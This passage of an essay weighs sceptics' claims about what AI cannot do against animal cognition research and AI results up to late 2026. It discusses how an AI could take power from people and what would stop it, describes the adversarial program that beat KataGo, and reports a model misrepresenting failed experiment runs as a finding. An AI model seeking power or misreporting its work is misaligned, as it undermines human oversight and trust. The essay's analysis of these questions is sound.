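### Feelings and needs

Researchers can test machines on irony, hidden objects, tools or causes, and the results have been mixed and have changed from one generation of systems to the next. Gärdenfors also says machines lack judgement in unfamiliar situations and skill at a craft. These are claims about performance too, though a fair test has to specify the situation or the craft. Having feelings and caring about the outcome are different, because a machine could lack both and still pass every test.

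The rat that spares its neighbour shows the difference between preventing harm and feeling for the one protected. Some table saws stop the blade within milliseconds when it touches skin, but nobody supposes that the saw feels for the carpenter. A defender of Gärdenfors could answer that a saw protects against one kind of injury, while an animal that feels another's distress can respond to kinds it has never met. Feelings would then matter to performance, and machines without them should fail in unfamiliar cases. Testing machines on such cases would show whether they fail, but not whether they fail because they lack feelings. Gärdenfors's own account of dogs counts against this defence, because in it a dog's sheepish look affects people even though the dog has no idea of guilt.

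Gärdenfors does offer one argument that experience is necessary for a practical ability, that of living together. As Bergström reports it, creatures need to grasp that others have experiences, and they may need experiences of their own to do so. Bergström replies that bees and ants seem to live together without any experiences, as far as anyone knows. The results with GPT-5 also count against the argument, at least for simple games. Either GPT-5 anticipated an opponent without having experiences, or it has experiences and machines do not lack what Gärdenfors says they lack. He cannot easily say which, because his book concedes that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, although he says in the Lund article that computers are not.

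## Similar abilities in very different brains

Gärdenfors uses crows to show what machines lack. Crows also bear on whether an ability needs one particular kind of brain. If every animal that planned ahead or kept track of numbers had a brain like ours, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that nothing else would work. But separate lineages sometimes evolve a similar trait that their last common ancestor did not have. Biologists call this convergent evolution. Wings are a familiar example, since birds and bats evolved flight separately. Three kinds of animal are distant enough from us to be a useful test (all figures are approximate):

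| Animal | Last ancestor shared with people | Neurons | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 320 million years ago | 1.2 billion in the outer forebrain | Largely in clusters |
| Common octopus | 600 million years ago | 500 million in the whole body | Mostly in the arms |
| Honeybee | 600 million years ago | 1 million in the brain | Packed into about a cubic millimetre |

### Crows and parrots

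In mammals, the outer part of the forebrain, or pallium, is mainly neocortex, a sheet of cells that usually has six layers. Birds have a pallium but no neocortex, so researchers long assumed that they could do little real thinking. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) reports that one reviewer asked "What are you smoking?" when Irene Pepperberg began testing grey parrots in the late 1970s.

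The evidence has since changed most researchers' minds. *Cognition without Cortex* (Güntürkün and Bugnyar, 2016) compared parrots and corvids (the crow family) with primates, task by task, and found similar levels of memory, self-control and reasoning. One of its examples is the western scrub jay, which hides food to eat later.

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge tested whether these jays plan for the next morning. For six days, the researchers shut each of eight birds in one of two rooms every morning, alternating between the rooms. The birds got breakfast in only one of them. In the evenings they ate ground pine nuts, which they could not store. One evening, the researchers instead gave them whole nuts and a tray for hiding food in each room. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast. They had only one test, so they could not have learned from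 experience that hiding food there was useful.

The researchers ran a second experiment to check whether the jays just hid food wherever they had been hungry. This time the jays always got peanuts in one room and dog kibble in the other, and they mostly hid each food in the room where they did not get it. A built-in habit of spreading each kind of food around could still explain this result, but not the first.

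*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* raises a broader objection, that such feats may be special adaptations, like a jay's skill at hiding food, rather than signs of general ability. Ravens are better evidence because they do not normally use tools in the wild. In a 2017 experiment described by Güntürkün and colleagues, ravens chose a tool or a token over a small treat, then used it the next day to get a better treat. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, hand-raised ravens also did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a broad set of tests, except those of spatial skill.

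New Caledonian crows can make tools as well as use them. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues put food out of reach and gave eight of these crows short pieces that fitted together. Without any training, four joined the pieces into a tool long enough to reach the food.

Crows also have a sense of number. In 2015 Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder recorded single neurons while crows judged whether two pictures had the same number of dots. Some neurons responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it. Later experiments found neurons that responded to an empty display, as if to zero. Primates have similar neurons in their neocortex, which has layers, while the crows' neurons are in a region without layers.

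Crows may be able to produce nested sequences, an ability linguists often treat as distinctively human. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* reports that two carrion crows learned to peck at brackets in an order that put one pair inside another. Two birds are a small sample, and the psychologist Arnaud Rey has objected that ordinary learning by association could explain the result. Nesting brackets is also much simpler than forming a sentence.

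Birds' abilities do not match those of primates exactly. Güntürkün and Bugnyar report that crows and ravens will wait several minutes to exchange food for something tastier, but at most about 20 seconds for a larger amount of the same food. Chimpanzees will wait several minutes for a larger amount.

### How so small a brain manages it

A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. Birds' neurons are small and tightly packed, which partly explains how the two animals can have similar abilities. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. Parrots had between 227 million and 3.14 billion neurons in the pallium, and songbirds, which include crows, had between 136 million and 2.17 billion (Lewis, 2016, *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*). These birds' brains have about twice as many neurons for their weight as a monkey's.

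The count does not fully explain the similar abilities, because a chimpanzee still has about six times as many of these neurons as a raven. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons between sensing and acting matters most. Crows have about as many of these in their whole pallium as chimpanzees have in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that handles planning and control. They admit that this comparison makes crows look closer to chimpanzees than they are, because chimpanzees have more such neurons elsewhere.

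They also argue that birds and mammals solve problems by similar mental steps. Like monkeys, pigeons find it harder to tell two numbers apart when the numbers are close together. Young corvids and children make the same mistakes about hidden objects, in the same order. Clever birds and mammals also share four features that seem to have evolved separately: many neurons between sensing and acting, a control area like the prefrontal cortex, a rich supply of dopamine to that area, and shifting patterns of activity that hold information in mind. Güntürkün and colleagues suspect these are "hard to replace", though they call the list speculative.

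A sceptic could argue that because the same four features evolved twice, every capable mind may need something like them. But the features matter because of what they do, and other materials might serve the same functions. Dopamine, for example, carries feedback about which actions succeeded, and so does the reward signal used to train a machine. Birds are therefore strong evidence that thinking does not require a neocortex, but much weaker evidence that a capable mind could work by entirely different steps.

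### How separately bird and mammal brains evolved

If crows and apes inherited the same mechanisms for thinking from a common ancestor, their similar abilities would be weak evidence that different designs can work. Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 examined how much of these mechanisms birds and mammals share.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. In all three animals, one set of neurons receives the signals, a second combines them and a third sends the result elsewhere. The researchers injected embryos with a chemical that marks neurons formed at about that time. In one of the chick's two main circuits, the receiving neurons formed first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them and the combining neurons form last. This chick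 circuit also grew from a part of the embryo that in mammals mostly becomes areas for smell and emotion. The researchers conclude that the circuits evolved separately and ended up alike.

They assume that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor would still develop in the same way, which not all biologists accept. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) instead compared gene activity in individual cells. Neurons that quieten others were very similar in birds and mammals, while many of those that excite others had diverged. But some excitatory neurons in birds resembled those in the deep layers of the neocortex, and Zaremba says in Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025) that these probably have a common origin. The third team found a similar resemblance in the DNA switches that turn genes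 on and off, as described in VIB's *A new view on 300 million years of brain evolution* (2025).

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the first study, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison also fits the other two studies. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but both formed them from a front limb inherited from a common ancestor. Likewise, birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, partly from inherited cell types. However, all three teams studied chickens, so their results do not explain why crows are cleverer than chickens.

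### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was probably a small, worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains independently, but about two thirds of their neurons are in their arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues found that an arm disconnected from the brain still made a normal reaching movement when they stimulated its nerves or skin. The brain can apparently start a reach without working out each bend of the arm.

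Biologists used to doubt that an octopus could use sight to steer a single arm to a chosen place, because a boneless arm can bend anywhere and its position is very hard to track. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested this in 2011. An octopus had to push one arm through a tube into a clear maze with three compartments, one of which held food and a visual marker. The route took the arm out of the water, so the octopus could not follow a trail of chemicals with its suckers. Six of the seven octopuses learned to guide the arm to the right compartment. When the researchers made the maze opaque, the animals could no longer find the food reliably, so they must have been using their eyes.

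A monkey can also guide its hand by sight, but its brain contains an orderly map of its body. Researchers have looked for such a map in the octopus's brain and have not found one. The octopus is therefore better evidence than the crow that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. Reaching for food is much simpler than planning, though, and few studies have tested whether octopuses can plan.

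### Insects

Desert ants search for food on nearly featureless ground and then run straight home. They get their direction mainly from the sky. To find out how they measure distance, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf trained ants to walk along a channel to food 10 metres from the nest. The researchers then glued pig bristles to the legs of some ants as stilts, shortened the legs of others, and let them all head for home in another channel that had no nest. The table shows how far the ants went before they started to search for the nest.

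| Legs | Changed just before the walk home (metres) | Changed before both walks (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.2 | – |
| On stilts | 15.3 | 10.6 |
| Shortened | 5.8 | 10.3 |

Ants on stilts took longer steps and went too far, while ants with shortened legs stopped too soon. Ants that walked both out and back on their altered legs got the distance about right, so neither injury nor clumsiness explains the errors. The ants seem to keep something like a count of their steps. This method is accurate in nature, where an ant's legs stay the same length.

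Bees can learn a rule that sounds more abstract. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to enter a maze past a coloured disc and then fly towards the same colour for sugar water. The bees then matched striped patterns, which they had not seen in training, more often than chance. Some transferred the rule between smells and colours. Other bees learned to choose whichever option was different.

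This does not show that bees have a concept of sameness like ours. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues reproduced much of the bees' success with a simple simulated network based on the insect brain. The network had no concept of sameness. It only responded less strongly to something it had just met. By Morgan's canon, we should not credit the bee with more than that. The bee still solves the task and gets the sugar, but it might fail on comparisons that do not involve something it has just met.

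### Other worlds and other minds

The ant on stilts looks foolish only to someone who can see that the nest isn't there. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll thought that an animal's behaviour makes sense only in terms of the world as its species senses it, which he called its Umwelt. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he described the Umwelt as a piece cut out of the surroundings people see.

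His best-known example is the tick, which an older translation, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, describes at length. A female tick has no eyes and waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin of mammals. She then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and starts to drink. She will drink any liquid at the right temperature, even if it isn't blood. These three signals are enough to get her a meal, and almost nothing else in the wood affects her.

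The idea is also useful for judging machines, such as the language model that receives "100" as one token instead of three digits. Von Uexküll would have resisted this use of it, because he insisted that animals are subjects and not machines.

In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman made a broader proposal. He wanted researchers to stop looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that do not, and instead to survey what different systems can do, what mechanisms could explain it, and the many ways the systems differ. In later work he compared designs with the needs they serve. He did not expect any one design to be the right one, because a design can suit one set of needs and fail at another. Shanahan's *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) includes in this space animals, extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but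 never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

Sloman's proposal is a plan for research and does not establish that the space contains powerful minds unlike ours. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) offers a proof that there are infinitely many possible minds, but he begins by equating minds with software. Anyone who thinks a mind has to be alive would reject that premise.

### What the animals have in common

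Crows, octopuses and bees are all alive, have bodies and are products of evolution. They all think with neurons, which their common ancestor probably already had. Roli and colleagues, who hold that only living things can improvise, could accept every result described here. The animals are evidence against narrower claims, such as the claim that planning requires a neocortex, but they cannot show that a mind could exist without life or a body.

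None of these animals has anything like human power, either. Perhaps the closest any of them has come to a contest with people is in Sydney, where cockatoos learned to open household rubbish bins. Güntürkün and colleagues report that the habit spread to 44 suburbs as the birds copied one another, and that residents responded with devices to keep the lids shut. The birds were inventive and had a culture of sorts, but their contest with people did not extend beyond the bins.

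One explanation is that great power depends on language and on a culture in which each generation adds to what the last one knew. The animals fit this quite well. A common octopus lives for only a year or two, and the mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so she cannot teach her young. Crows live longer and learn from each other, but they have no known way to pass on a detailed plan. However, crows also have no hands and far fewer neurons than people, so the comparison doesn't show that language and culture make the difference. If they do, machines differ from crows in an important way, because developers train language models on a large part of what people have written.

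## What deployed systems achieve and where they fail

Sceptics' lists of things that machines cannot do are also predictions, and some are now old enough to check. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would still be unable to do five things in 2029, three of which appear in the table. Gärdenfors's 2024 review described the systems of the time and set no dates, but he used their failures to argue that AI won't take over the world, and that argument works only if the failures last.

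| Claim | Made by | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot handle cases outside its training domain | Gärdenfors, 2024 | Wrong as a general rule, though performance often drops |
| A chatbot's answers get flatter as a conversation goes on, because it loses track of the context | Gärdenfors, 2024 | Partly right in 2025 |
| AI will not turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Marcus, 2022 | Models have done this for difficult new proofs, though "any" asks for more |
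| AI will not reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | Marcus, 2022 | Models have written far longer programs, with bugs |
| AI will not work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Marcus, 2022 | Apparently still correct |

The claim that AI systems cannot work outside their training domains has held up worst. The leading models scored below 1 per cent on the ARC video games in March 2026, and Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent later that year. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar test with Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released in 2026, about which models have less information than they do about the original. Astra won 35 per cent of its runs at the hardest setting, compared with about 95 per cent for the best human players. A system that could not work outside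 its training domain should have won almost none. The sequel is close to the original, so a sceptic could count both as one domain, but if sceptics widen the domain after every success, their claim no longer predicts anything.

Gärdenfors's argument about conversation has better support. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave language models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, largely because the models settled on an answer too early and then stuck to it.

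### Chess without human games

In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. Deep Blue proved him wrong by using fast calculation and a lot of chess knowledge that people had programmed in. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with only the rules.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two things: a probability *p* for each possible move, and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). During training AlphaZero played against itself. Before each move it used the network to guide 800 simulated continuations, and it favoured the moves that the simulations chose most often. After each game, the training program adjusted the network to reduce this penalty (plus a small term that keeps the network's adjustable values from growing too large):

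(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*)

Here *z* is the actual result and π(*a*) is the share of simulations that chose move *a*. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player wins (*z* = 1), the first part of the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part trains the network to predict which moves the simulations will choose most often. The simulations usually find better moves than the network does alone, so the network improves by learning to predict them, and the improved network then makes the next simulations better.

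After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs. In a 1,000-game match it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Arguments about the limits of imitating people don't apply to AlphaZero, because it learned without human games. However, it had a perfect simulator and a clear result at the end of each game, which most tasks lack.

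Match results don't show how AlphaZero chose its moves, so Lisa Schut and colleagues examined its network in a study published in 2025. They compared sequences of moves it preferred with worse ones it rejected, and searched for directions in its internal numbers that separated the two. They kept only the directions that a second network could learn from example positions and that were not already present in human games. They then gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these directions, let them study AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four improved. This is modest evidence because there were only four players, but it suggests that AlphaZero had found ideas that the best human players lacked and could learn.

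KataGo, a free Go program built on AlphaZero's method, plays better than any person, but it can be beaten by unusual tactics. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program only to find its mistakes, and by 2023 that program was winning more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and won 14 games out of 15. Millions of games of self-play had not covered a kind of position that a person can understand in minutes, so Gärdenfors's worry about unfamiliar cases was justified in this case.

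### Counterexamples and proofs

Mathematical results from 2026 are stronger evidence about discovery than games are, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. In December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem by an internal version of Claude.

The problem concerns operators, rules that turn each vector into another and respect addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves anything out of it. When a globe spins, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. With complex numbers and any finite number of dimensions above one, every operator has an invariant subspace besides the two trivial ones, the zero vector alone and the whole space. The question was whether this is also true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. A vector there can be an endless list of complex numbers,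 (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …), as long as the sum of |*x*ᵢ|² is finite. The shift operator, for example, turns this list into (0, *x*₁, *x*₂, …). It leaves no single line invariant, but lists that begin with 0 still begin with 0 afterwards, so they form an invariant subspace.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator, meaning one that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor, has a non-trivial closed invariant subspace. A closed subspace contains the limits of its own sequences. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without such a subspace, but their examples were in Banach spaces, which have lengths and not necessarily angles. Claude built an operator without one on Hilbert space by linking small blocks of shifts. To prove that an operator *T* has this property, one has to show that for every non-zero vector *x*, combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x*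 and so on come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space. Any closed invariant subspace that contains *x* also contains these combinations and their limits, so it must be the whole space.

Claude also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate checking programs accepted the proof. When the auditors removed the word "closed" from the theorem, making the statement false, Lean rejected the proof.

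Claude's operator is a counterexample, as were most of the famous AI results before it. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, pointed out this pattern in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. He was referring to the unit distance conjecture and three other results, two of them from a set of ten problems that OpenAI had just solved. Gowers called the results "extraordinarily impressive" and accepted that models can prove difficult statements, but thought the strongest statements they had proved did not match the strongest they had disproved.

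His explanation is that broad knowledge and a huge number of attempts often help in finding an example, while proving a theorem takes more of what he calls a nose, a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. When he worked on open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he kept getting replies saying that it had reduced the question to a narrower one, "which sounds very promising until it has happened five times". He suspects that models have little chance to learn this sense from published mathematics, because papers leave out the dead ends. A system fast enough to try everything also gains little from learning when to stop.

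The line between the two kinds of result is not entirely clear. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of the four, is a set of polynomials, and anyone with algebra software can check that a determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output. A machine can discard thousands of bad guesses this way. No such quick test exists for an operator, because there are infinitely many possible subspaces to rule out. Claude's counterexample therefore had to include a proof of a general statement.

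Results from November also weakened the pattern itself. The Riemann hypothesis is a general statement about the infinitely many zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals zero. It says that all of them, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. On 10 August, two days before Gowers's post, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude had proved this for at least 67.2 per cent of them, up from 41.6 per cent. In November a mathematician at the company announced that he had solved the whole problem with Claude's help (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). That month's news also included an OpenAI system's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous version of the theory behind the forces inside atomic nuclei and a proof that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Within about three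 months of Gowers's post, models had therefore contributed to proofs at least as important as their counterexamples.

That does not settle whether they have a nose. Gowers's own test is whether they can produce a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The card game Set has 81 cards with four features, each of three kinds, and players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in every feature. At most 20 cards can lie on the table without such a trio. The cap-set problem asks how fast this maximum grows with the number of features, *n*. Earlier upper limits were only slightly below 3ⁿ, the total number of cards. The 2016 solution, a short argument that nobody had expected, cut the limit to about 2.756ⁿ. Applying Gowers's test requires experts to read a new proof and judge how surprising its method is. They could not do that for Yang–Mills in mid-November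 because OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written version, as Linford (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. Gowers expects models to pass eventually.

### A compiler and a billing system

Ordinary users give AI long tasks most often in software development. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C Compiler With a Team of Parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how he started them and then mostly left them to work on their own. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

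Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents left progress notes for later sessions. The notes are a practical answer to Gärdenfors's point about losing the context, even if they fall short as a form of memory. The compiler also had real defects. It relied on an existing compiler for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than code from that existing compiler with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones.

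A compiler suits this way of working unusually well because the language has a written standard and thousands of test programs already exist. When the agents all got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini had the existing compiler build most of the files so that each agent could look for a different bug in the rest.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on ten jobs from private company code, such as getting bills and taxes right, often across several connected services. The code and the solutions are not on the public internet, and each company has its own conventions. This makes it a fairer test of Gärdenfors's claim than writing a compiler, since models have been trained on many compilers. The best system, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, completed 38.8 per cent of its attempts, so it can do some of this work, but not reliably.

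Systems do better on general office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, taking about 40 minutes per task.

### Uneven abilities at work

People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things. Mitchell argues in her essay in The Yale Review that this is not true of AI, whose abilities are "jagged". She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". She therefore distrusts benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that companies use to advertise their models. The bar exam is a reasonable guide to what else a person can do, because someone who passes it has probably not memorised much of the internet, but it may not be a reasonable guide for a model. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before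 its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, presumably because it had seen the earlier problems or their solutions.

Developers have since replaced some of the systems in her examples, including the models that subtracted the small kiwis. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, tried Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he finds that the unevenness "is no longer about simple errors", which makes it harder to describe. He thinks the model almost qualifies as AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer.

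Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to describe the remaining gaps by giving models its own staff's work. In October 2026 it set six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, its own workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. Staff then scored the work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

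Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes, so the 65 per cent figure does not mean that the models could do that share of the work. Astra, for example, designed a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to write, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

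In November Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reports that none of six newer models reached the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the 17-point gap supports Mitchell's view that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

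In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people. These weaknesses resemble the lack of a nose that Gowers describes. A model working on a proof can use Lean to reject bad attempts, but a research project has no similar check for dull or badly designed experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes another Epoch test, of innovation in AI research, where the early evidence also suggests the answer is "no".

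The Epoch scores probably understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because the staff dropped one task that had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks as models master them keeps the test useful, but a model can then keep failing the test while it takes over more and more of the job. Task selection also affects the lowest scores. The best model scored only 12 per cent on GDPx, a set of specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents the set as a test for the most advanced models, and a low score on tasks chosen for their difficulty is weak evidence about ordinary work.

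### How much of the work people did

One success proves that something can be done, but it doesn't show how often. A system that solved ten problems may have attempted twenty or ten thousand. A success also doesn't show how much the machine did by itself. Claude at first doubted its result on the zeta function, and Anthropic says it reached the result "after some encouraging prompts". Anthropic's researchers also read and confirmed the invariant subspace paper and improved its presentation. Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he designed the tests that the agents used to detect their mistakes.

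People may also have supplied the main idea years earlier. In December 2026 an OpenAI model proved that "exotic" four-dimensional spheres exist. These are spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if creases are allowed, but not if the match must be smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such sphere and that the accompanying papers describe infinitely many. OpenAI's papers give two routes to the result, one of which uses "lasagna modules", a tool that the mathematician Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that a research programme the three had helped to develop had succeeded. Human mathematicians also build on each other's work, so the discovery is no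 less real, but it is unclear whether the model could have made it without that programme.

Controlled experiments can measure part of the human share. In a pilot study described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, gave people eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. It randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 as a helper. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Because everyone worked with a model, the study measures how much better the newer helper was but can't show how far either model would have got alone.

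## The case that power does not require a human-like mind

The models that proved theorems and wrote a compiler in 2026 also made mistakes that a competent colleague would not make. Many sceptics find such mistakes reassuring. They reason that a system without common sense must be a long way from AGI, and that machines therefore won't take control of the world any time soon. Häggström calls this the common sense argument. One of his examples is an automatic camera that was supposed to follow the ball at a football match but followed a linesman's bald head instead.

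The sceptics' argument depends on step 2, the claim that great power requires human-like intelligence. Häggström complains that "common sense" is just a label for whatever humans still do better. He also argues that neither people nor machines have to be better at everything. AI systems already beat people at some mental tasks and lose to them at others. If a machine following a bald head proves that machines lack common sense, then a person losing to a chess program proves that people lack it. He would rather ask which abilities a machine would need to take power from people.

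His tentative answer is that skill at board games probably matters little, but language probably matters a great deal, because people exert much of their control over the world by talking and writing. The ability to build better AI may matter most. He wrote this in 2021, when GPT-3 was a year old, and thought larger language models alone might supply the crucial ability. A sceptic could accept his question and answer that taking power requires nearly every ability people have. His essay doesn't rule that out, but someone would have to argue for it, and the common sense argument assumes it.

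### A puzzle solver that knew nothing about corners

Häggström uses Sokoban as evidence that great skill can exist without common sense. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. People discover this within about a minute. The puzzles are hard because a solution can take hundreds of pushes, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

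Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021), in *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, trained a neural network to suggest pushes and to estimate how many steps remained. Before each push, a search program used the network to run 1,600 simulated continuations, much as AlphaZero does. An untrained system almost never solves a hard puzzle, so it has no successes to learn from. The researchers therefore let it practise on easier versions that kept only some of the boxes. For each version, the training program kept a running record *h* of past results, from 0 (always failed) to 1 (always solved). After each attempt it gave the version a priority of

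(*s* − *h*)²

where *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success on a version that the system had mostly failed, with *h* at 0.1, earned a priority of 0.81. A success on one it nearly always solved, with *h* at 0.9, earned only 0.01. Practice therefore concentrated on puzzles that the system was just beginning to solve.

Four specialised programs had all failed on 225 of the 3,362 puzzles in the researchers' collection. The new system solved 179 of those. One of the solutions had 210 steps, and the researchers estimated that a leading older program would have needed 682 days to find a solution.

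Bart Selman said in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that the network had learned subtle things he considered beyond any human player, but had no general idea of a corner. It avoided a particular corner only if it had already seen a box get stuck there. His students didn't believe this until they ran the experiment. An earlier paper on the project, *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reported that training the network on harder puzzles made it worse at easier ones.

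The 2021 paper compared the system with other programs, not with people, so "superhuman" is Selman's own judgement. Still, the system did something no earlier program could, while lacking an insight every beginner has. Häggström adds that nobody has given a clear reason why the same could not happen with a bigger task, such as taking over the world.

There is at least one fairly clear reason to doubt it. The program could succeed despite its ignorance because it practised on the very puzzles it had to solve. It could push a box into every corner on the board and lose only time. It also had the exact rules, so it could simulate any push perfectly, and no opponent was trying to stop it. A machine trying to take power from people could not practise the whole attempt, and one early blunder might lead them to switch it off before it could learn from the mistake.

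But the reason applies less to current systems than to the Sokoban program. A language model has read about most of the traps people know of, and it can practise many of the separate skills, such as writing software or negotiating, without attempting anything larger. Sokoban therefore shows that skill can come without common sense in a closed game with clear rules, but it doesn't show how far that extends.

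### One score for every mind

The Sokoban program was brilliant at one thing, and it is not obvious how much that should count towards its intelligence overall. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offer a formula that would settle such questions for any system at all:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions based on what it has seen so far. Each *μ* is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum includes every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

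Each extra bit in *K*(*μ*) halves the weight of an environment, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents for guessing 10.

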